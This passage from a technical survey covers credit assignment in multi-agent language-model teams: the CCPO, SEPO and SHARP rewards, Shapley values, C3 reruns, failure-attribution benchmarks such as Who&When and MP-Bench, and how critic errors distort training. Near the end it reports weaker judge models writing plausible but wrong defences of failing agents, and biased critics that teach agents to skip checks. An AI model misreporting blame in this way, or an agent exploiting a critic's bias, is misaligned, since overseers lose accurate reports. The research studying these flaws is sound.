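The solo answer never depends on the Thinker's message, so $R_{\text{solo}}$ is a valid baseline for the Thinker. Li and colleagues prove that it can reduce noise compared with a shared reward that has no baseline. But GRPO already subtracts the average score of the attempts at the same problem, and the solo results then add noise of their own. In their experiments, the team attempts each problem four times. Suppose all four joint answers are correct, but only the first two solo answers are. The Thinker's first two messages then get a negative advantage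 and the last two a positive one, only because of luck in the solo attempts. With the shared reward, all four would get an advantage of zero. The luck averages out over many rollouts, but it still adds noise, so CCPO's gains under GRPO probably don't come from a less noisy signal for the Thinker. They could come from the Solver's mixed reward or from the way CCPO rescales the scores.

### Agents that grade each other

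The same paper introduces SEPO, which uses judgments instead of reruns. The judges are the Thinker and the Solver themselves, not a separate critic. Each agent rates its own work and its teammate's on a fixed scale. An agent's combined rating is

$$s_i = \eta\, p_i^{\text{self}} + (1-\eta)\, p_j^{\text{peer}},$$

where $p_j^{\text{peer}}$ is the rating from its teammate. The program converts the ratings into shares, $w_i = s_i/(s_1+s_2)$, and subtracts the agent's average share over the attempts at the same problem to get a bonus $B_i$. The reward is

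$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.2\,B_i & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ -1 - 0.2\,B_i & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\eta$ is ½. The Thinker rates its own work 0.8 and the Solver rates it 0.4, so the Thinker's combined rating is 0.6. The Solver rates its own work 1 and the Thinker rates it 0.8, so the Solver's combined rating is 0.9. Their shares of the total are 0.4 and 0.6. If each agent's average share is 0.5, the bonuses are −0.1 for the Thinker and +0.1 for the Solver. The Thinker then receives 0.98 for a correct answer and −0.98 for a wrong one, while the Solver receives 1.02 and −1.02.

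So after a failure, the agent with the higher rating gets more of the blame. This makes sense if the ratings measure how much each agent influenced the answer, but it penalises the better agent more if they measure how well each agent worked.

The adjustment can't exceed 0.2, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. But this limit applies before normalisation. If all four attempts are correct and the Thinker's rewards are 0.98, 1.02, 0.98 and 1.02, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1. These are as large as the advantages when two answers are wrong and two are correct. When a team's attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, the ratings determine the whole update.

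### The same optimiser, three rewards

Li and colleagues trained teams on 7,500 mathematics problems using GRPO or GSPO, a related optimiser that limits changes at the level of whole responses instead of individual tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| Agents | Optimiser | Untrained | Shared reward | CCPO | SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
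| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSPO | 54.0 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 |
| Olmo3-7B | GSPO | 82.6 | 87.0 | 84.4 | 87.0 |
| Olmo3-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSPO | 73.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 87.4 |

Under GRPO, CCPO beat the shared reward with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 problems. Each result comes from a single run, and if the two signals were equally good, one of them would still win all four comparisons one time in eight. On the other test sets, CCPO was ahead in nine comparisons and behind in five. The differences ranged from +15 to −12.5 points on a competition test where each problem is worth 2.5 points.

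Under GSPO, the methods did not rank consistently. Across all the test sets, CCPO beat the shared reward seven times, lost five times and tied three times, while SEPO won six, lost three and tied six. With Olmo3-7B on MATH500, CCPO scored 2.6 points lower than the shared reward, and SEPO matched it.

The compared systems also used different amounts of compute. CCPO adds a solo answer to every rollout, so four rollouts per problem require twelve responses instead of eight. A shared-reward system could have used the four extra responses for two more rollouts.

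The task may leave little room for better credit assignment to help. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from teams trained with CCPO, accuracy fell by only 4.6 points with the smallest model and by 1.4 and 1.6 points with two larger ones. Even a perfect measure of the Thinker's contribution can't improve a team much if the Solver does almost as well without the Thinker.

### Shapley values and shortcuts

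*Who Deserves the Reward? (2026)* applies removal to a team with more members. In its method, SHARP, a planner divides a question into subtasks and hands them to workers, which search the web or run code. All of them are copies of one model with different prompts. To measure a worker's contribution, the program hides its report, lets the planner finish without it and subtracts the new score from the old one. Each worker's reward is

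$$0.9 \times \text{team result} + 0.9 \times \text{contribution} + 0.1 \times \text{valid tool use}.$$

The planner's contribution term is proportional to the average of its workers' contributions, with negative contributions counted as zero. The term is therefore the same whether the planner calls a harmful worker or a useless one.

SHARP is described as "Shapley-based", but it measures only how the result changes when one worker is removed from the full team. The Shapley value would also average in the worker's effect on smaller teams. If two workers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so SHARP measures both contributions as zero, whereas the Shapley value would divide the credit between them. After training with SHARP, about 13% of worker calls helped the result, 4% harmed it, and 83% made no measurable difference.

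With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 over four sets of search questions, against 30.81 for MATPO, a similar team trained on a shared reward. SHARP's reported 14.05% improvement over multi-agent systems is relative to the average of four systems, one of them untrained. Its improvement over MATPO alone is 5.7%. A cleaner test of contribution rewards compares SHARP with and without them on MuSiQue, where questions require combining several facts. SHARP scored 47.00 without them, 47.60 when only the planner received them, 48.00 when only the workers did, and 50.76 when both did. With 200 test questions, the total gain corresponds to seven or eight answers.

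A measured contribution can be wrong if the verifier is wrong. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties didn't exist yet, and the planner answered accordingly. When the program hid this report, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican". *Who Deserves the Reward?* presents the worker as harmful, so the answer key presumably named that party. A critic that read the report might have recognised it as accurate.

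In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents estimate their own contributions by reasoning about the task, then negotiate transfers of reward. In one example, an escape room, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can gain 10 by leaving through a door. The Shapley value gives each agent 4.5 of the total gain of 9. But the formula the agents apply after a task replaces an agent's contribution to each possible subteam with its contribution to the full team, so it measures only how much the team would lose without that agent. If neither agent can gain anything alone, each could then claim the whole 9. *Shapley-Coop* uses these estimates to divide rewards between agents, not to train them.

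For some teams, Shapley values can be computed without any reruns. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines them for teams that deliver a list of findings, where a smaller team's score is the score of its members' combined findings. Suppose there are four true findings, and agent A reports the first two while agent B reports the second and third. Each agent alone scores 0.5 and both together score 0.75, so each one's Shapley value is 0.375. This method credits agents for what they report but not for how they influence their teammates, so if B found the third item because of a hint from A, A gets no credit for the hint.

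Yang and colleagues propose a combination of measured and judged credit. Reruns determine agent $i$'s Shapley value $\phi_i$, and a judge, which can be a language model, then divides it among the agent's $k_i$ messages. The judge labels message $t$ with $s_{i,t} = +1$ if it fits the agent's overall effect on the team, −1 if it works against that effect and 0 if it is neutral. The message's reward is

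$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i \left(\frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i)\right),$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the agent's average label and $\lambda$ is at most ½. If an agent with a Shapley value of 0.6 writes three messages with labels +1, 0 and −1, and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the rewards are 0.35, 0.2 and 0.05. If its Shapley value is −0.3, they are −0.175, −0.1 and −0.025, so the message that contributed most to the harm gets the largest penalty.

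Agent $i$'s rewards add up to $\phi_i$ whatever the labels are, so a mistaken label can shift credit between that agent's messages but can't shift blame to a teammate. This is an advantage over a critic that scores every agent directly.

The protection doesn't extend to failed attempts. When the team scores zero, Yang and colleagues replace Shapley values with a judge that reads the record up to different points to find the message that first put the team off track. With binary search, this takes about four checks for 16 messages. However, if an agent repairs one mistake and a teammate makes another, the search may find the later mistake instead of the first. On a task that the team almost always fails, nearly all the training would depend on these judgments. Without experiments, it's unclear whether the protection in successful attempts is worth the reruns.

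### Reruns against predictions

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing predicted and measured credit directly. Its method, C3, replaces an agent's message rather than removing the agent. It returns to the point where the agent wrote the message, samples several alternatives and lets the team finish from each one. An alternative's advantage is its average final score minus that of the other alternatives. Suppose a Reasoner writes two plans and an Actor answers four times from each. If three answers from the first plan and one from the second are correct, the plans get advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. The four answers to the same plan can also be compared directly with each other. C3 requires a complete record of everything that can affect later agents, including tool-call results and any memory contents.

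To test the estimates, Chen and colleagues ran 16 new continuations of each alternative and ranked the alternatives by average score. Rankings based on four continuations correlated at 0.69 with this reference ranking, almost as high as the 0.73 between two reference rankings based on 16 continuations each. A value function trained on the same rollouts reached only 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap.

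That value function learned only from the team's scores, without a language-model judge's instructions and written explanations, so it is not a critic in the sense used here. A judge might rank the messages better or worse. No published experiment seems to have compared a separate language-model critic with reruns on the same rollouts, or trained the same team on both with one optimiser. Researchers could easily start with C3's reference by having a critic score the same alternative messages and comparing the result with the 0.69 and 0.29.

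Chen and colleagues also examined what happens when the Solver, or any later agent, receives an empty message, as in CCPO. In 150 problems with a three-agent team, this changed the estimated value of the first agent's presence by an average of 0.16 in absolute terms. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and a removal score can still be a safe baseline for training. But the shift matters when comparing agents with each other, so the score can be a poor measure of how much credit each one deserves.

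In two-agent teams trained with responses limited to 512 tokens, C3, which uses measured credit, scored 82.8% on MATH500 over five runs. A comparison system that gave every message in a rollout the same team-based advantage scored 74.5%, and multi-agent PPO scored 69.3%. Some of C3's gain probably comes from learning to finish within the limit. The gain was much smaller with up to 2,048 tokens, where the untrained team already scored 88.5% and training raised this to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with multi-agent PPO. The average over four tests rose from 63.0% to 65.3% with C3 and to 64.2% with multi-agent PPO, but each trained score comes from a single team.

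### What the reruns cost

The table counts the extra work for one rollout by a team of $n$ agents.

| Credit signal | Extra work per rollout |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | None |
| Critic that reads the whole rollout | One critic call |
| MAPPA's critic | One call per action |
| SEPO | Two ratings from each agent |
| CCPO | One solo answer and one check |
| SHARP | One partial rerun per worker |
| Shapley values from $M$ sampled orders | Up to $M \times n$ reruns |
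| Exact Shapley values | Up to $2^n$ reruns |

With ten agents, leaving out each one in turn takes 10 reruns, and sampling 20 orderings of the agents takes up to 200. A critic could judge the whole rollout in one call if the record fits into its input. Yang and colleagues' combined method needs both the reruns and a judge that labels every message.

Counting calls isn't enough to compare the compute that critics and reruns need, because they involve different work. A critic reads a long record and writes only a few numbers, but it is often a much larger model than the agents. A rerun uses the smaller agents, but they have to generate their text again. SHARP's reruns raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, even though they can run in parallel. After training, the team used about 9% fewer tokens per question, which could offset some of the extra compute in a system that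 answers many questions.

Reruns can even save compute if they replace ordinary rollouts. C3 gets eight final scores from ten messages (two plans and four answers to each), while eight separate rollouts by the same two agents require sixteen. In the experiment with the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than multi-agent PPO. Agents that work in parallel and never read each other's answers get no such saving, but Ben-Gal and Tong's removal contributions don't need any new answers in that case, because the router only has to choose among those that remain.

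Long chains require much more computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that the computation C3 needs grows with the length of the record and the number of messages. In a chain of ten agents, continuing four alternatives to every message four times each would take 720 new messages from later agents. The results may also contain little information about early messages. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of the opening message in half and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten.

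The correlation fell mainly because the alternative opening messages hardly differed in value, with the variance of their true values dropping from 0.077 with two agents to 0.003 with ten. A critic can judge the opening message without waiting for nine others, but if that message makes so little difference to the result, a critic that gives the alternatives very different scores is probably rewarding something else.

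## How often does a language model blame the right agent?

The experiments described so far test critics indirectly, by measuring what agents learn from the critics' rewards. A more direct test is to give a language model the record of a team's failed attempt and ask which agent caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution and mostly study it to debug teams of language models, but a critic needs much the same skill to assign rewards during training.

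The standard test set is Who&When, published in 2025, which contains 184 records of failed attempts by 127 teams. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) count 126 records from teams that a program assembled for each task, averaging 8.7 steps, and 58 from a team designed by hand, averaging 51.6 steps. In each record, human annotators marked the decisive step and the agent that took it. The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

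The Who&When paper tested three ways of asking language models about these records. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole record and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers decisive. In binary search, it decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then divides that half again, and so on. The method the paper rated best named the right agent in 53.5% of records and the right step in 14.2%.

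No method was best at identifying both the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. On the shorter records, the all-at-once method found the right agent 54.3% of the time and the right step 12.5% of the time. The step-by-step method scored 35.2% for the agent and 25.5% for the step. Random guessing would score 29.1% and 19.1%, so the all-at-once method was worse than chance at finding the step.

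### Newer models on the same records

By late 2026, the results on these 184 records were much better.

| Method | Language model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three original methods | – | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| All at once | GLM-5.2 | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| All at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |

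*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores. Its method links each step to the earlier steps whose content it uses. The language model then looks for steps that may violate the task's requirements, traces where each problem came from, and checks whether a later step corrected it. In one record, a team had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A web agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the team answered five instead of six at step 19. The ranking was right, but the assistant had skipped the film in tenth place and used the one below it. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the annotators had.

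CoLFA uses fewer tokens than the all-at-once method, which matters for a critic that has to process thousands of rollouts. It works backwards from the final result, shows the model the connected steps in detail and summarises the rest. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it used 10,700 tokens per record, compared with 12,400.

Much of the progress in finding the right step comes from better prompts. With a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the all-at-once method found the right step in 9.8% of records. When Luo and colleagues gave the same model the full text of every step with their own prompt, it found the right step in 39.1%. Selecting and organising the steps raised this to 46.7%. Accuracy in finding the right agent changed much less, from 61.4% to 57.6% and then to 66.3%.

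The all-at-once method also often names a step close to the right one. With GLM-5.2, its answer was within one step in 46.7% of records and within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA's figures were 57.1% and 71.7%, so its large lead in exact answers shrinks to about three points when any answer within three steps counts. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect trouble with numbering steps rather than with understanding what went wrong.

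A strong model can do well with simple prompting. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 was prompted this way and named the right agent in 66.7% of the shorter records and 82.1% of the longer ones. These percentages fit test sets of 63 and 28 records. If those were the sizes, overall accuracy was 71%, give or take about nine points. A small model can also do well after training. *AgenTracer* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on failures that were made by replaying attempts and inserting faults. It beat much larger general models from 2025 by up to 18%.

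It is unclear how much higher scores on Who&When can go, because its records contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts and messages they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure in at least 21% of the records.

On other datasets, accuracy varies widely. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful attempt exactly and then inserts an error. It keeps only the errors that turn success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so its labels come from an intervention instead of an annotator's judgment. On 300 of its text records, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the right step 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the all-at-once method. Better labels may explain the high scores, but inserted errors may also be easier to spot than agents' own errors. LongRCA has much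 longer records, with 156 steps on average, and Luo and colleagues didn't give the models the right answers. CoLFA, with two smaller models, named the right agent in about 52% of these records and the right step in 22% to 24%.

### Does a failure have one cause?

All these scores assume that each failure has a single decisive mistake, but a failure can result from several mistakes. Suppose a planner asks for data from the wrong year and an analyst then confuses thousands with millions. If either mistake alone would make the answer wrong, correcting only one still leaves it wrong, so neither meets the definition of a decisive step. Suppose instead that the analyst's only mistake was to ignore a warning about the year. Correcting either agent's mistake would have prevented the failure, and the planner's counts as decisive only because it came first.

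In their benchmark, TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. An analyst whose job included checking the year would be blamed in TraceElephant but not in Who&When. Neither answer is complete for training, because the planner should learn to ask for the right year and the analyst should learn to heed warnings.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies such cases with MP-Bench, a benchmark built from 289 records. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

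The benchmark's creators conclude that a failure can have several valid explanations. For example, one expert may expect the team to search the web first, while another thinks it is fine to start by writing code. But experts can also disagree because one overlooked something or marks steps more freely than the others. Annotators agreed more in TraceElephant, where they had to choose a single step. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

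MP-Bench had each model read every record three times and ranked the steps by how often the model marked them. It then scored how well this ranking matched the experts', with a maximum of 1 and the most weight on steps that all the experts marked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on records from automatically assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31. On the longer records from a hand-designed team, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. Groups of three models from different developers did somewhat better, scoring up to 0.82 on the automatically assembled teams and 0.50 on the hand-designed team.

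According to In and colleagues, models seemed bad at failure attribution only because earlier benchmarks accepted one answer. Their results only partly support this, because a ranking score is more lenient than exact accuracy and can reward a model for listing several plausible steps. Still, listing several steps is closer to what a critic does in training, since a critic can lower the scores of two agents that both made mistakes.

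### Estimating causes from the record

Language models tend to blame the agent where a failure becomes visible, such as the one that reports "no results found", when the real mistake was an earlier search query that was too narrow. Ma and colleagues address this with causal inference, a family of statistical methods for separating causes from mere associations. Their method first works out which agents used which others' output and follows these links backwards from the failure. It then gives each agent $j$ a score,

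$$\phi_j \times (Y_j^{\text{cf}} - Y),$$

where $\phi_j$ is an approximate Shapley value, $Y$ is the actual outcome, and $Y_j^{\text{cf}}$ is the estimated outcome if the agent had worked normally. The agent with the highest score gets the blame. A separate procedure ranks the steps by their estimated effect on the outcome.

The outcome $Y_j^{\text{cf}}$ is simulated rather than obtained from a rerun, so this is not a measured contribution. Ma and colleagues also reverse the direction of the data flow and state that each link then points from cause to effect, but in their own example, bad data from one agent makes the next agent fail, so the cause runs in the same direction as the data. Following links backwards is a sensible way to search for the source of a failure, and removing this part of the method lowered accuracy by about eight points, but neither point shows that the links are causal.

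The method found the right step in 36.2% of the shorter records and 18.2% of the longer ones, compared with 25.5% and 7.0% for the best of the three original ways of asking. It was no better overall at naming the agent, scoring 48.5% on the shorter records and 56.8% on the longer ones, against 54.3% and 55.2%. Ma and colleagues tested on only a tenth of the dataset, about 18 records, so one record can change the overall result by more than five points. Methods from 2026 that just prompt newer models more carefully have done better.

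A repair experiment by Ma and colleagues is more convincing. They took 50 failed attempts, had GPT-4o revise the step their method identified as the cause of failure, and reran the task from there. The success rate was 37.8%, compared with 18.3% after a random change and 15.4% with no repair. The diagnoses were clearly useful, but the experiment didn't include repairs based on a language model's own reading of the record, so it doesn't show that the causal method was necessary.

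### One guilty agent among four

Even a critic that is often wrong can provide a useful training signal. Suppose one agent in a team of four causes every failure, and a critic blames the right agent with probability 0.535. If its errors are random, each of the three innocent agents gets the blame with probability

$$\frac{1 - 0.535}{3} = 0.155.$$

If the blamed agent receives −1 and the others receive 0, the guilty agent averages −0.535 and each innocent agent −0.155. The gap of 0.38 is the part of the signal that separates them. A perfect critic would produce a gap of 1, while a shared penalty would produce none, because all four agents would receive −1. In general, for $n$ agents and accuracy $p$, the gap is

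$$p - \frac{1-p}{n-1} = \frac{np - 1}{n-1},$$

which falls to zero when the critic is no better than chance.

The weaker signal has to be averaged over more rollouts. The difference between the guilty agent's penalty and one innocent agent's has a standard deviation of 0.74, about twice its average. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average takes about 378 failures. At DeFA's accuracy of 72.3%, the average difference is 0.63 and 105 failures are enough. Raising accuracy by 19 percentage points therefore reduces the number of failures needed by more than two thirds.

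This works only if the errors are random, because repeatedly blaming the same innocent agent produces an error that doesn't average out. Some evidence suggests the errors aren't random. In records from the hand-designed team in TraceElephant, models found 52% of the decisive steps that occurred in the last third of a record but only 8% of those in the first third.

### From debugging to training

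During training, a critic usually sees more than the models tested on Who&When did. In TraceElephant, a model that could search the complete record, including each agent's inputs and the tool logs, named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. With only the agents' outputs and no description of the team, accuracy was 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. A model that had the complete record but not the task's correct answer scored 59% for the agent and 26% for the step. Letting the model rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy from 30% to 33% and hardly changed agent accuracy.

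MAPPA's critic has only some of these advantages, because it receives the correct answer only when it scores the final agent and can't see whether a later agent corrected a mistake.

A critic that scores individual actions needs to find the right step as well as the right agent. With GLM-5.2, the all-at-once method named the right agent but the wrong step in at least 44.6% of the records, and DeFA did so in at least 19.6%. This error may not matter if the agent acts only once, but if it acts ten times, training could discourage one of its good actions instead of the bad one.

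The biggest difference is that a critic used in training also scores successful attempts. All the records in Who&When are failures, and the prompts tell the model to find the mistake. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an earlier study of 150 records in which agents often failed to check their work "even in successful runs". A model that reads only a failed record may blame the missing check, although teams can succeed without it. LLM-MCA's critic could notice this because it reads a batch of rollouts together, but MAPPA's critic scores each action separately.

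TraceElephant could help test how critics handle successes. It recorded 380 attempts, of which 160 succeeded, but tested models only on the 220 failures. Giving a critic records of both successes and failures, with the outcomes hidden, would show how often it seriously faults an agent whose team succeeded. Some of those judgments could be correct, because an agent can make a harmful mistake that its teammates repair, so comparing the critic's scores with reruns would be an even better test.

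The failures in Who&When come from teams that ran on GPT-4o, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026). But agents improve during training and their remaining mistakes become subtler, so a critic that is accurate at the start may become less accurate later.

### Do the critic's reasons show the real cause?

Supporters of language-model critics count the critics' written explanations as an advantage because people can read and check them. On MP-Bench, GPT-5.1 compared the explanations with the experts' reasons and gave those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of about 8 out of 10. This score measures agreement with experts who had also only read the record, so an explanation gets a high score if it makes the same plausible mistake as the experts.

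Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers can't tell from a finished record whether something caused a failure or just happened alongside it. They want researchers to restore the situation at the point in question, change only the supposed cause, and let the same agent continue. Suppose a critic writes that the team failed because the analyst ignored a warning about the year. Researchers could go back to that point, change only how the analyst handles the warning, and run the rest several times. If the team still fails as often as in unchanged reruns, the explanation is wrong. But one successful rerun wouldn't prove it right. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 15.4% of failed attempts succeeded when rerun without any repair.

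Reruns also have to restore the original run's state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a test where tools sometimes failed at random. With a failure rate of 20%, the restored runs agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases, because the saved states left out the position of the random-number generator. Restoring that position removed all the differences. The researchers wouldn't have noticed the problem if they had only compared the restored runs with each other.

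A critic's explanation may leave out some of what the critic detected in the record. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the decisive step from the internal activity of small language models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the step in 47.6% of the shorter records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information about the decisive step than their answers show. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may have picked up patterns in the dataset, such as where mistakes usually occur, that the models never used to judge the agents.

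Weaker models can also write persuasive explanations for wrong judgments. *Verifying the Verifiers* asked language models whether a failure in software engineering was the agent's fault or came from a defect in the task. The best model could run code and tests, and it agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Weaker models blamed the task too often and wrote plausible defences of the agent, which a person who read only the explanation might well accept.

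Explanations can still help when somebody uses them and checks the result. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve an agent's written instructions, and its accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original revision method. In MAPPA, however, the agents learn only from the critic's score, so finding a mistake in the explanation helps only if someone corrects the score before the next update.

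## How do the critic's mistakes spread through the team?

The harm a wrong score does depends on the cause of the error. Suppose an agent sees $o$ and takes action $a$, which deserves the score $q(o,a)$. The critic's actual score is

$$c = q(o,a) + k(o) + d(o,a) + \varepsilon.$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ is random and averages zero. The offset $k(o)$ is the same whatever the agent does, as when a critic marks down every answer to a hard question. The behavioural bias $d(o,a)$ depends on the agent's action, as when a critic gives extra points for confident language. The average update is then

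$$\nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, q(o,a) \;+\; \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\, d(o,a).$$

The noise averages out over many rollouts, and the offset cancels for the same reason a baseline does. Only the behavioural bias changes what the agent learns in the long run.

Suppose a database agent checks its queries half the time. Checking deserves a score of 0.6 and skipping the check deserves 0.5. The probability of checking is a logistic function of one parameter, and the baseline is the agent's average score. The table shows how far one rollout moves that parameter.

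| Critic's error | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.025 | 0 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 | +0.025 | 0.1 |
| Offset of 0.2, baseline not yet adjusted | +0.025 | 0.1 |
| Offset of 0.2, baseline adjusted | +0.025 | 0 |
| 0.15 too much for skipping the check | −0.0125 | 0 |

The agent learns to check its queries with the noisy critic, although reducing the standard error to a tenth of the average update takes 1,600 rollouts. With the biased critic, it learns to skip the check, and extra rollouts make it learn this more reliably.

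A constant offset in the critic's scores can bias an agent's behaviour if the agent decides how many actions to take. MAPPA adds up an agent's scores, so scoring every action one point too high gives the agent another reason to take more turns.

### When does it help to ask again?

Noise is the easiest error to reduce, because a critic can judge the same thing several times. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin and colleagues tested this with LCA in three games. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to open a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent heals victims while the other clears the rubble blocking the way to one of them. In Pistonball, five pistons push a ball to the left.

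Lin and colleagues ranked pairs of situations with a handwritten rule, then flipped some rankings at random so that 70% or 80% remained correct. They trained LCA's scoring network on either one corrupted copy of the rankings or four separately corrupted copies, to imitate a critic that answers each question once or four times. They trained three teams with each version of the network.

Agents learned faster and earned higher returns with four copies than with one in all three games. The difference was largest in Two-Switch. When 70% of the rankings were correct, agents failed with one copy, but some learned useful policies with four. When 80% were correct, agents with four copies reached the best possible returns.

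Repeated queries help because they reduce the share of pairs the critic gets wrong. At 70% accuracy, a single query gets 30% of the pairs wrong. With four independent queries, the majority answer is wrong for only 8% of the pairs, and another 26% are tied. A tie does little harm in LCA because it leaves the reward close to zero. At 80% accuracy, four queries reduce the share of wrong pairs from 20% to 3%, with 15% tied.

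Repetition works best in this case because the errors in each copy were independent. If a critic misunderstood the game and got the same 30% of pairs wrong every time, querying it four times would not correct those errors.

Real critics make both kinds of error. When Lin and colleagues had a compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 rank each pair twice instead of once, agents learned faster and reached the best possible returns, except in Pistonball, where one query had already been enough. At least some of this model's errors therefore differed between queries. GPT-4o had trouble understanding the physics of Pistonball, which is likely to cause recurring errors, and agents learned more slowly from its rankings than from those of a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters.

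The handwritten rule also had a flaw. In Victim-Rubble, it always favoured clearing the blocking rubble first, even when the agent was passing another piece that it would have to come back for. Agents learned slightly more slowly from this rule than from GPT-4o's rankings. Applying the rule repeatedly could not have corrected the flaw, because it gives the same answer every time.

Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a critic is right. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models that compared pairs of answers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the critic for MAPPA's mathematics team. When Gemini judged the same pairs again, its agreement with itself was 0.988, where 1 is perfect. Yet it chose the answer in its favoured position about 62.5% of the time, while an unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time. The tests used a temperature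 of 0, which makes a model's answers nearly repeatable. A higher temperature would make the answers vary more, but averaging them would remove only this extra variation and leave the preference for a position.

### How one wrong score changes everyone's update

A mistake about one agent can affect its teammates in the same update if the program normalises all their scores together. For example, if four agents should score 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5 but the critic gives the third agent 1.0, the error can change the other three agents' normalised scores.

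| Agent | Deserved score | Advantage | Critic's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.4 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.43 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +1.41 | 1.0 | +1.71 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.43 |

The wrong score raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 0.07 to 0.23. The critic judged agents 2 and 4 correctly, but training now makes their actions less likely. The penalty for agent 1, which did the worst work, shrinks by 40%.

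A single mistake has much less effect in a large batch. MAPPA's mathematics batches contain at least 96 actions, so a score that is 0.4 too high raises the mean by at most about 0.004. But if each of three agents acts once per rollout and the critic always overscores the same role by 0.4, the mean rises by 0.13 regardless of batch size.

Even with this consistent error, the other agents don't learn the wrong behaviour on average, because the error lowers the advantages of all their actions by the same amount. It mainly makes their learning slower and noisier. They can learn the wrong behaviour, however, if the program normalises each rollout separately, as in the example. If the critic overscores the analyst whenever the planner writes a long plan, the planner's advantage falls each time it writes one, so it learns to avoid long plans because of an error about the analyst.

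Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, calculate how much pooling can distort the size of an agent's updates. Let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the mean and standard deviation of agent $k$'s rewards, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ those of the whole team. Compared with normalising each agent separately, pooling multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s update by approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

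Suppose one agent takes a tenth of the team's actions and averages 0.9, the other agents average 0.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.1. The factor is 5.7 for this agent and 0.48 for the others. This agent's updates are about 2.4 times as large as they would be with its own statistics, mainly because of the gap between 0.9 and the team's mean. That gap is the same for all of the agent's actions, so it can't be used to tell which were better.

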